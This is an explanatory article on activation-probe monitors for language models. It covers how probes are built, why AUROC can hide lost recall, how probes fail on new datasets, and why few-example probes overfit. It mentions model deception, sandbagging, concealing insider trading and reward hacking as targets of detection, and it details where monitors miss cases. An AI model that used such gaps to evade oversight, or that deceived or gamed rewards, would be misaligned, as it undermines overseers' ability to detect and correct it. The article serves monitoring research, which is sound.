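# Why probe-based detectors lose recall on new prompts

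## How a probe-based detector is built and scored

A probe-based detector monitors a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While the model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers that users never see. A small classifier, called a probe, turns some of these numbers into a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. Developers want to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, answers that deceive the user, and other behaviour that may not be evident from the text alone.

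A probe adds little to the cost of running a language model because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. By contrast, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double the running cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind uses in Gemini against cyber misuse.

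A probe-based detector often catches nearly every case among the prompts its builders fitted it on, but a much smaller share among new prompts. This can happen even when users are not trying to evade it. It happens mostly because builders choose many parts of the detector by looking at data.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which each activation holds 3,584 or 4,096 numbers.

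A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$, the score is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation extends along it. When the direction represents one trait, such as fear or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the score is called a trait score.

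In an invented model whose activations hold only two numbers, the activations average (3, 1) under instructions to flatter the user and (1, 1) under instructions to be frank. The difference is (2, 0). Scaled to length one, this gives the direction (1, 0), so a new activation of (2.5, 4) has a sycophancy score of 2.5. The 4 does not affect the score because the two averages have the same second number.

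A template is a fixed pattern over one or more trait scores or directions. The detector flags an input that matches the pattern closely enough.

### One detector, step by step

Nghiem and colleagues describe all the steps in building and scoring a probe-based detector. Their monitor looks for emergent misalignment, in which narrow extra training (on insecure code, for example) makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. It flags checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during that training, rather than single prompts, but the steps for a prompt detector are much the same.

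The team first wrote contrasting system prompts (standing instructions to the model) for each trait, five that embody it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one side told the model it was safe and responsible, and the other told it that it had no safety constraints. They paired each system prompt with the same 30 user questions, which made 150 texts per side. Other teams have used far more text or far less. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. An early post from Anthropic used only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered yes and the same question answered no.

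The choice of data can affect the detector even at this stage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes requests, then removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by a few telltale words.

Next the builder runs the texts through the model, records activations, and decides which tokens count, a step called pooling. Nghiem and colleagues kept only the final token of the input, while Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules and chose a learned weighted average because it had the best mean result on their development datasets, though another rule did slightly better on the test datasets.

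Pooling can greatly affect how many harmful requests a detector misses. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of short cyberattack requests and 99.1% of requests placed within hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Averaging over that much harmless text nearly eliminates the signal from one harmful passage.

Builders usually use data to choose the layer, too. Nghiem and colleagues computed candidate directions at several layers, added each direction to the model's activations, and measured how strongly the output changed while staying coherent. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, in which the builder repeatedly fits on one part of the data and scores on the rest. Builders often make several choices in one search. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes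 a search over layers, four pooling rules and three strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small), which selected the combination with the best cross-validated score.

Then comes the direction itself, which always depends on the data. Nghiem and colleagues took the difference of means,

$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}\rVert},$$

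where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the average activation under the prompts that embody the trait and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ the average under those that contradict it. Dividing by the length of the difference gives $\mathbf{d}$ length one. The common alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights little by little until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Sofroniew and colleagues started from averages too, but found that matters unrelated to emotion could move their scores. They therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral text and removed its main directions of variation from their emotion vectors.

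Before looking at any results, Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits from the safety literature for their detector: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. A builder with 171 emotion directions could instead use data to choose, by scoring each direction on labelled examples and keeping the best few.

The detector must combine several trait scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$ into one verdict. The simplest method is a weighted sum, $T=a_1s_1+\dots+a_ks_k$, whose weights the builder sets by hand or fits. *GAVEL* (2026) instead joins activation-based elements with logical rules. Nghiem and colleagues measured how far each checkpoint had moved along the seven directions and fitted a regression from those distances to the rate of misaligned answers. They had good reason not to rely on a single number, since two of their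 training runs had moved about equally far along the main axis of change, yet one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. They used data both to fit the regression and to choose the method, comparing three kinds of regression on the calibration data and the held-out data before adopting one as their standard.

Finally, the builder estimates the alarm threshold $\tau$ from data. The detector fires when the score exceeds $\tau$. Nghiem and colleagues set $\tau$ at a predicted misalignment rate of 6%, guided by cross-validation on their calibration data. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate validation set, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

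### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from three training datasets held out from calibration. The counts below follow from their published error rates.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints | 213 | 4 | 217 |
| Safe checkpoints | 5 | 246 | 251 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 213 of 217, or 98.2%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 5 of 251, or 2.0%. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more true cases but also more harmless ones.

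Operators need a very low false positive rate because harmless inputs vastly outnumber harmful ones. At one million harmless prompts a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 daily false alarms. The rate also depends on which harmless prompts are counted. At the same threshold, the averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues fired on 1.05% of ordinary short prompts and 11.4% of innocent cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, reports that its probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, but they measured that rate on chat unrelated to deception. The paper adds that the probe sometimes fires when deception is merely the topic.

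Researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC equals the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose two true cases score 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1. The true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

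AUROC thus averages over every threshold, including those no operator would use. To calculate how much this can hide, assume that scores for harmless and true cases are normally distributed with the same spread, and let the separation $d$ be the distance between their means in standard deviations. Holding false positives at 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. Recall is then $\Phi(d-2.33)$ and AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

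| Separation | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |

When the separation falls from 3 to 2, AUROC falls by six points and recall falls by half. AUROC stays high because a typical true case still scores above most harmless prompts. But the threshold is set so high that only about 1% of harmless prompts score above it, and most true cases no longer reach it.

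Real scores are not so tidy, but the gap shows up there as well. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited monitors in four settings. On high-stakes prompts, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text reached an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold locked in advance to allow at most 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of true cases. (The threshold proved stricter than intended and let through under 1% false alarms, which accounts for some of the misses.)

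In another of Gao's settings, attackers hid instructions in the material that an AI agent was reading. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the AUROC is calculated over single runs and the alarms are counted over groups of ten attempts at one task. If each of ten harmless runs has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the group has a 40% chance of at least one. The threshold must therefore be much higher to keep the whole group's rate at 5%, and few true cases exceed it.

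Recall can collapse while AUROC stays the same. Suppose that on new prompts the scores of true and harmless examples all drop by one standard deviation. The ranking does not change, so with a separation of 3 the AUROC remains 0.98. But the threshold stays fixed, so recall falls from 75% to 37%. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports a direction that separated a fine-tuned coding model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000, yet scores crossed the alarm threshold in none of 143 audited contexts. That AUROC measured how well the direction distinguished the two models' activations, which was not what the alarm was meant to detect.

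A builder who picks the detector with the highest AUROC may pick the wrong one. In an exploratory run on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a probe to do well only at low false positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% false positive setting rose from 78% to 81%. The evidence is thin, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made recall much worse.

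### Four kinds of test data

A recall figure means little unless the reader knows which data it comes from. The weakest test uses the fitting data, the examples from which the builder computed the direction. Performance on that data is in-sample, as is performance on data used to choose any other part of the detector, such as the layer, the traits or the threshold. For example, if the builder used a set of prompts only to choose the best of twelve configurations, performance on those prompts is still in-sample.

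New responses to the same prompts are only partly new data. A language model picks its words with some randomness, so its answers to a prompt vary, but the topic and wording of the request stay the same. A careless split can put the same prompts in both the training and test sets without anyone noticing. In the refusal data that Gao audited, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. This overlap had little effect on measured recall, which at the 5% setting was 72% on the full test set and 71% on the 762 requests that weren't in the training set.

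New prompts of the same kind come from the same source or recipe as the prompts used to build the detector, but were not used to fit it or to make any choice about it. These are held-out prompts in the proper sense. The detector's optimism is the gap between its in-sample performance and its performance on these prompts.

New datasets or scenarios differ in kind from the data the builder fitted the probe on, which is called distribution shift. McKenzie and colleagues fitted their probes on requests written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. If a builder compares the score on the fitting data directly with the score on a test like this, optimism and distribution shift may both contribute to the drop.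 The builder needs a score on held-out prompts of the original kind to tell how much each contributed.

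## What studies have measured on new prompts and new datasets

Probes fitted on plenty of data lose very little performance on held-out prompts from the same source. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes on seven open models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy on the held-out fifth of the prompts ranged from 98.8% to 100%. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their best AUROC on held-out prompts was 1.000 for deception, 0.996 for high-stakes requests and 0.976 for sycophancy. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, got between 0.982 and 1.000 on three deception datasets with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

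No in-sample score can exceed 1, so these probes had an optimism of two or three points at most. Optimism may be larger for detectors that use a template built from a handful of prompts or a few traits picked out of a long list, which none of these studies did.

All three studies also tested their probes on new datasets, where the losses were much larger.

### Harmful requests

Wang and colleagues made the most direct measurement of lost recall. For each model, they fitted a support vector machine to the final token's activation at the last layer. This type of classifier places its boundary as far as possible from both groups of examples. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which are also public.

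They then tested the probes on three datasets that were not used to fit them. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. (The HarmBench results are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests about 200 prompts.) Dolly contains only harmless instructions, so the error rate on it is the false positive rate. The table shows averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results.

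| Harmful prompts used for fitting | Accuracy, same source | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, AdvBench | False positives, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 21% | 29% | 16% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.3% | 3% | 6% | 7% |

The highest recall was 43%, on AdvBench, and the lowest was 0%, on HarmBench. Recall depended heavily on which of two sets of harmful prompts the team used for fitting. Both sets gave almost the same accuracy on held-out prompts from the same source, so that accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either one.

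Wang and colleagues kept the threshold the classifier had set, but changing it would not have fixed the probes, because they no longer tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones. In six of the seven models, the probe fitted on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. If the harmful prompts had still tended to score higher, any threshold would have flagged a larger share of them than of the harmless prompts.

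In other cases a probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its threshold no longer works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to two later versions of each model, one retrained for reasoning and one for chat. Retraining had rotated the direction for harmfulness by up to 35 degrees, yet AUROC stayed about the same. Changing the prompts hurt performance more than changing the model. A threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Raising the threshold would remove those false alarms, but the probes would then miss more of the harmful requests.

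### Deception

Research on deception has produced some of the best results on new datasets and some of the worst. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report the best. They fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B using two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and the other containing answers from short role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as a trading agent that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The recall of 95–99% given earlier comes from these tests, whose scenarios were quite unlike the fitting data.

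That recall depends on an easy comparison, though, because the 1% false positive rate applies to unrelated chat, while the AUROC compares deceptive answers with honest ones. If we again assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.96 gives a recall of only 56% when the 1% limit applies to the honest answers. An operator who expects many honest answers in tempting situations should plan for a recall closer to 56%, at least on the hardest dataset.

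Probes on smaller models have done far worse on the same material. An independent test ran Apollo's released responses through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It fitted each probe on one of three datasets (287 role-play dialogues, 171 insider-trading dialogues and 932 sandbagging dialogues) and scored it on the other two. On held-out dialogues from the same dataset, the models' mean AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets, the mean of 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Probes fitted on role-play ranked the sandbagging answers backwards, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27. Flipping the sign would raise these to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a builder needs labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the sign is wrong.

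This doesn't refute the Apollo result. The small models only read answers that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, and a model may well process its own deception differently from another model's.

Kumar's study avoids that problem because each model wrote its own answers after a prompt that told it to be honest or deceptive. The study used three datasets of 2,000 examples each: factual questions with an instruction to answer truthfully or falsely, role-play conversations, and questions from MASK, a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe. Kumar fitted probes on 60% of each dataset and kept 20% for testing. He had stated in advance that if deception corresponds to a single direction, a probe fitted on one dataset should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others. None of the 24 tests across datasets reached that threshold, and the scores ranged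 from 0.147 to 0.874, with a mean of 0.52.

Kumar also checked whether the probes failed because he had used the wrong layer, since the best layer differs between datasets. For the two largest models, he refitted each probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset, and the mean AUROC fell slightly.

Bajwa and Poesio fitted deception probes on 306 true statements, each paired with an instruction telling the assistant to be honest and another telling it to deceive. The assistant's words were the same under both instructions, and the probes read only those words. On two new datasets combined, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.722, but results differed greatly between the two datasets.

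- On AI Liar the best probe reached 0.992. This dataset has 27 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive version. As in the fitting data, the assistant's answer is identical in both, and only the situation described beforehand makes it a lie.
- On Roleplaying the best probe reached 0.706. This dataset has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers use different words.

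The combined score is close to the Roleplaying score because Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 examples. The near-perfect score comes from few scenarios, in a dataset built much like the one used for fitting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with their larger model.

Detectors made by fine-tuning whole language models also do worse on new types of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Anthropic, fine-tuned models to answer whether they had lied. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, trained detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98–0.99 when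 asked a plain question, without any fine-tuning.

Some of that loss may come from incorrect labels. When the team had GPT-5 review the labels, about a quarter changed, and they doubt that every case they labelled as a lie is one. A detector trained on one kind of lie can't transfer to another if many of the examples labelled as the second kind aren't lies.

### High-stakes requests

Probes that detect high-stakes requests have performed better on new data. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on about 8,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on 6,461 examples from six outside datasets, all different in kind from the training data. The mean AUROC was above 0.91.

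The probe's 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate, reported earlier, looks low beside that AUROC, but the best language model monitor McKenzie and colleagues used caught only 55% at the same rate, so many of the missed cases were hard for any detector. The probe may have lost some recall on the new data, but we can't tell how much from the 43% figure alone.

Scores will probably be lower in ordinary use. GPT-4o labelled the test data, and the team removed every example that it rated as borderline or was unsure about, but real traffic contains many such examples. The team also balanced each dataset so that half the examples were high-stakes. This doesn't affect recall or AUROC, but it means the results don't show how many false alarms an operator would get when high-stakes requests are rare.

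Adding 32 labelled examples from the new source raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language-model monitors. The new examples came from the same datasets as the test, so these results no longer measure performance on an unfamiliar source. They do suggest that the activations already contained the necessary information and that the original probe had not fully used it.

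A change that looks drastic to a human reader can have little effect on a probe's performance. In a 2026 student project, Wiryadi translated the test datasets into Indonesian, a language absent from the fitting data. The probes' mean AUROC fell by about one point, from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B.

Bajwa and Poesio fitted five probes on 1,500 examples per class from the synthetic dataset of McKenzie and colleagues, but got much worse results. They tested on 2,984 conversations collected by Anthropic, one of the outside datasets from the earlier study. AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 for all five probes, and the best scored 0.774 on the new data. McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 on those conversations with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

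### Monitors for misuse and reward hacking

Most of the results so far come from fairly standard probes. Google DeepMind and Anthropic set out to build probes that would keep working on real traffic, and their results show how much probe design can matter.

The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed almost every cyberattack request inside a very long prompt. An attention probe hardly did better, missing 10.0% of attacks in short prompts and 87.9% in long ones. They then tried a probe that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result, so that harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the signal. This probe missed 8.6% of attacks in short prompts and 3.0% in long ones, although its training data contained no long prompts.

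False positives did not explain the windowed probe's improvement, since it flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.2% of ordinary long ones. Another design missed none of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, so false positives need to be checked alongside recall.

The windowed probe still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, in which an innocent conversation gradually becomes malicious, even though its training data included such conversations. All test sets differed in kind from the training and validation data, and no prompt appeared in more than one split. However, Kramár and colleagues singled out this probe after comparing test results, so its results may slightly overstate its performance.

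Another solution is to fit the probe on the kind of prompts it misses. When the fitting data included long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks. Training cost 22 times as much, because activations for up to a million tokens per prompt take so much memory.

No design was best on every test set, and larger comparisons have found the same. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used 29 datasets with 168,440 cases in total. It fitted each design on 28 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every dataset. More complex probes did better overall. But on InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads, the simple linear probe had the highest recall, and MultiMax, a design from the Gemini work, had the lowest.

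In Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fitted linear probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, in many forms, including other languages, ciphers and the templates people use to get around a model's safety training. The test set of roughly 6,500 harmful prompts mixed familiar and new kinds. About 4,000 were dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which also appeared in the fitting data. The other 2,500 came from people looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

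On these prompts, the two better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra compute. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than even the smallest classifier. The team scored the detectors with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the low end. This is closer to what an operator needs than ordinary AUROC, but it doesn't measure what share of attacks either kind of detector caught.

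The newest claim of success concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for instance by copying the answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a direction computed as a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond the data used to fit them and catch cases that a second model misses when it reads the first model's written reasoning. The company found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. At these rates, a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time, so a convincing test must report the false positive rate on honest runs as well as the number of hacks caught.

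### The results side by side

The table compares scores on data most like the data used to fit the probe with scores on other kinds of data. Where a study tested several probes, each cell gives the best result. Three of the seven studies report only AUROC for new kinds of data.

| Study | Target and model | Similar data | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful requests, seven models from 4 to 72 billion parameters | Accuracy 98.8–100% | Recall 0–43% |
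| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Deception, Llama-3.3-70B | – | AUROC 0.96–0.999; recall 95–99% at 1% false positives on unrelated chat |
| Kumar | Deception, Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters | AUROC 0.98–1.00 | AUROC 0.15–0.87 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC 1.000 | AUROC 0.722 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | High-stakes requests, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC 0.996 | AUROC 0.774 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC 0.976 | AUROC 0.879 |
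| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes requests, Llama-3.3-70B | – | AUROC above 0.91; recall 43% at 1% false positives |
| Kramár and colleagues, averaging probe | Cyberattack requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall 86% | Recall 1% (long prompts) |
| Kramár and colleagues, windowed probe | Cyberattack requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall 91% | Recall 97% (long prompts) |
| Hopkins and colleagues (retrained models, not probes) | Lies, Gemma 3 | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.70–0.75 |

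Most scores in the "similar data" column come from held-out prompts rather than the data used to fit the probe. The gap between scores on that fitting data and scores on new datasets would usually be at least as large.

### Do probes lose most of their recall?

On new prompts from the same source, the well-supplied probes above clearly do not. On new datasets the answer varies from study to study.

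Wang and colleagues' probes lost more than half of their recall in all 28 combinations of model, fitting data and harmful test set. The averaging probe on Gemini lost nearly all of its recall on long prompts. Where a study gives only AUROC, the normal-curve assumption allows a rough estimate of recall at 1% false positives. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes fell from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.774, which would reduce recall from about 92% to 10%. Their sycophancy probes fell from 0.976 to 0.879, which would reduce it from about 68% to 25%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a drop of 0.1 in AUROC can eliminate most of the recall at a strict threshold.

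Apollo's deception probes, the windowed probe on Gemini, and the seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues are clear exceptions. The seven-trait monitor detected 98% of dangerous checkpoints from datasets that were not used to calibrate it.

Differences in fitting data seem to account for much of the disagreement between the studies. Wang and colleagues paired one harmless dataset with one harmful one, so any difference between the two could help the probe tell them apart. McKenzie and colleagues varied the topic, tone, length and language of their prompts and removed those with telltale words. But variety doesn't always help, since Hopkins and colleagues saw no improvement on the types of lies they had left out after combining several others in their training data. Adding examples from the new source helps more reliably, as with the 32 extra prompts in the high-stakes study and the long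 prompts in the Gemini study. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found the smallest losses on the datasets built most like their fitting data.

Model size seems to explain only part of the difference between studies. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that it is the likely reason their probes on an 8-billion-parameter model fell short of results on 70-billion-parameter models. McKenzie and colleagues measured the effect directly and found it small: mean AUROC was 0.887 with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 with 27 billion and 0.916 with 70 billion. This difference of about 0.03 is far less than the gap of about 0.2 between the two teams on the Anthropic conversations, although the first figure comes from averages over datasets and the second from a single dataset. The teams also used different layers and amounts of fitting data.

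Other studies show no consistent benefit from using a larger model. Kumar's mean AUROC across datasets was 0.53, 0.55 and 0.58 for the three smaller Gemma models, then 0.42 for the largest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama and Gemma models had lower recall than the smaller ones on both harmful datasets, while the largest Qwen model did better than the smallest. These results don't rule out that Apollo's probes benefited from a large model.

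The target behaviour probably matters too. A reader can tell from the words that a request about a failing dam is high-stakes, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believes, which the words may not reveal. That would fit the steadier results for high-stakes requests, though some of the highest scores in the table are for deception. Results can vary just as much within one behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging, yet a detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability with ASCII text worked well on models that played chess badly on purpose. Both involve pretending to be less capable. Across their experiments, surface similarity between two settings predicted success better than the type of lie did.

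## Fitting a direction to few prompts in many dimensions

Most of the probes compared above learned from hundreds or thousands of examples. A probe fitted to only a few dozen can separate those examples perfectly and still miss nearly every true case among new prompts from the same source. A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation, usually thousands in total, and a few dozen examples barely constrain those weights.

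People often train probes on fewer examples than the probe has weights. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which fits probes to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, notes that other recent work extracted meaningful information from a few hundred examples. *Before the Choice* (2026) fitted one probe on 2,625 examples, about half as many as the 5,376 numbers in each activation.

### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

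If three points on a plane are not all on one line, a straight line can always separate them by label, even when each is labeled "true" or "harmless" at random. With four points this may fail, for instance when the points are the corners of a square and only opposite corners share a label.

In $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane (the equivalent of a straight line) can likewise split any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. This is because a probe's score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, namely $d$ weights and one constant. Requiring a score of exactly 1 on each true example and −1 on each harmless one gives one linear equation per example. With $d+1$ points in general position, these equations have exactly one solution, and with fewer points they have infinitely many.

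A probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can fit 4,097 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Even with random labels, it could reach 100% recall with no false positives on those examples, but it would do no better than chance on new ones. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a version of this for a model in which each example has its own random component. When those components have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, some linear classifier almost surely reproduces every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

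*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelled activations from language models are often nearly linearly separable.

### How much separation the noise takes away

A difference-of-means probe also overfits, even though it does not search for a separating boundary. It is simple enough that the resulting loss can be calculated.

Suppose true cases scatter around one mean and harmless cases around another, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the difference between the two real means and $D$ its length. A probe pointing exactly along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ would have a separation of $D$.

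The builder has only $n$ examples per class. Each average is off by random noise with variance $1/n$ in every dimension, so the estimated difference is $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}=\boldsymbol{\delta}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ has variance $2/n$ in every dimension. That is small in any one dimension, but it adds up: the squared length of the whole error is about $2d/n$. In many dimensions a random error is also nearly perpendicular to $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so by Pythagoras

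$$\lVert\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\rVert\approx\sqrt{D^2+2d/n}.$$

This length is also the in-sample separation, because the probe measures the gap between the two sample averages along the very line that joins them. On new data the gap is the part of the real difference that lies along the estimated direction:

$$S_{\text{in}}\approx\sqrt{D^2+\frac{2d}{n}},\qquad S_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2+2d/n}}.$$

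The in-sample separation multiplied by the separation on new data is always $D^2$, so if noise makes the first four times too large, the second is four times too small.

The table illustrates this with calculated, not measured, values for a true separation of 3 in 4,096 dimensions. Each recall figure uses a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the same data.

| Examples per class | In-sample separation | In-sample recall | Separation on new data | AUROC on new data | Recall on new data |
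|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1 | about 100% | 0.7 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 200 | 7.1 | about 100% | 1.3 | 0.82 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 97% | 2.2 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 5,000 | 3.3 | 83% | 2.8 | 0.97 | 67% |
| Ideal direction | 3.0 | 75% | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |

In-sample recall falls as the probe gets better. With 50 examples per class, nearly all of the in-sample separation is noise, because meaningless labels ($D=0$) would give a separation of 12.8, compared with 13.1 for a real trait. The error shrinks to the length of the real difference at $n=2d/D^2$, about 910 examples per class here.

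With 50 examples per class, a threshold set for 1% false positives on the fitting data would fail differently. It would flag almost every new prompt, harmless or not, because fitting pushes the scores of the harmless examples it used about six standard deviations below those of new harmless prompts.

The formula also assumes independent examples, which repeated responses to one prompt are not.

### What real activations change

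The noise in real activations is strong along some directions and very weak along most others, so most directions add little error to a difference of means. If only $k$ dimensions are noisy, $k$ replaces $d$ in the formulas. With 100 noisy dimensions and 50 examples per class, recall on new data in the example above would be 57% instead of 5%.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers some evidence that 100 dimensions can contain the information a probe needs. Yoo and Skapars reduced Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the fitting data varied most. Within those 100 dimensions, probes trained on labelled examples of the test scenarios reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95.

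In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means probes to recognise texts that describe a breach of a written rule, in 20 areas such as data protection and healthcare. Their main model's activations have 2,048 dimensions. When the test texts came from the same area as the fitting texts, the mean AUROC was 0.888 with two pairs of examples, 0.939 with ten, 0.947 with twenty and 0.952 with all the available pairs.

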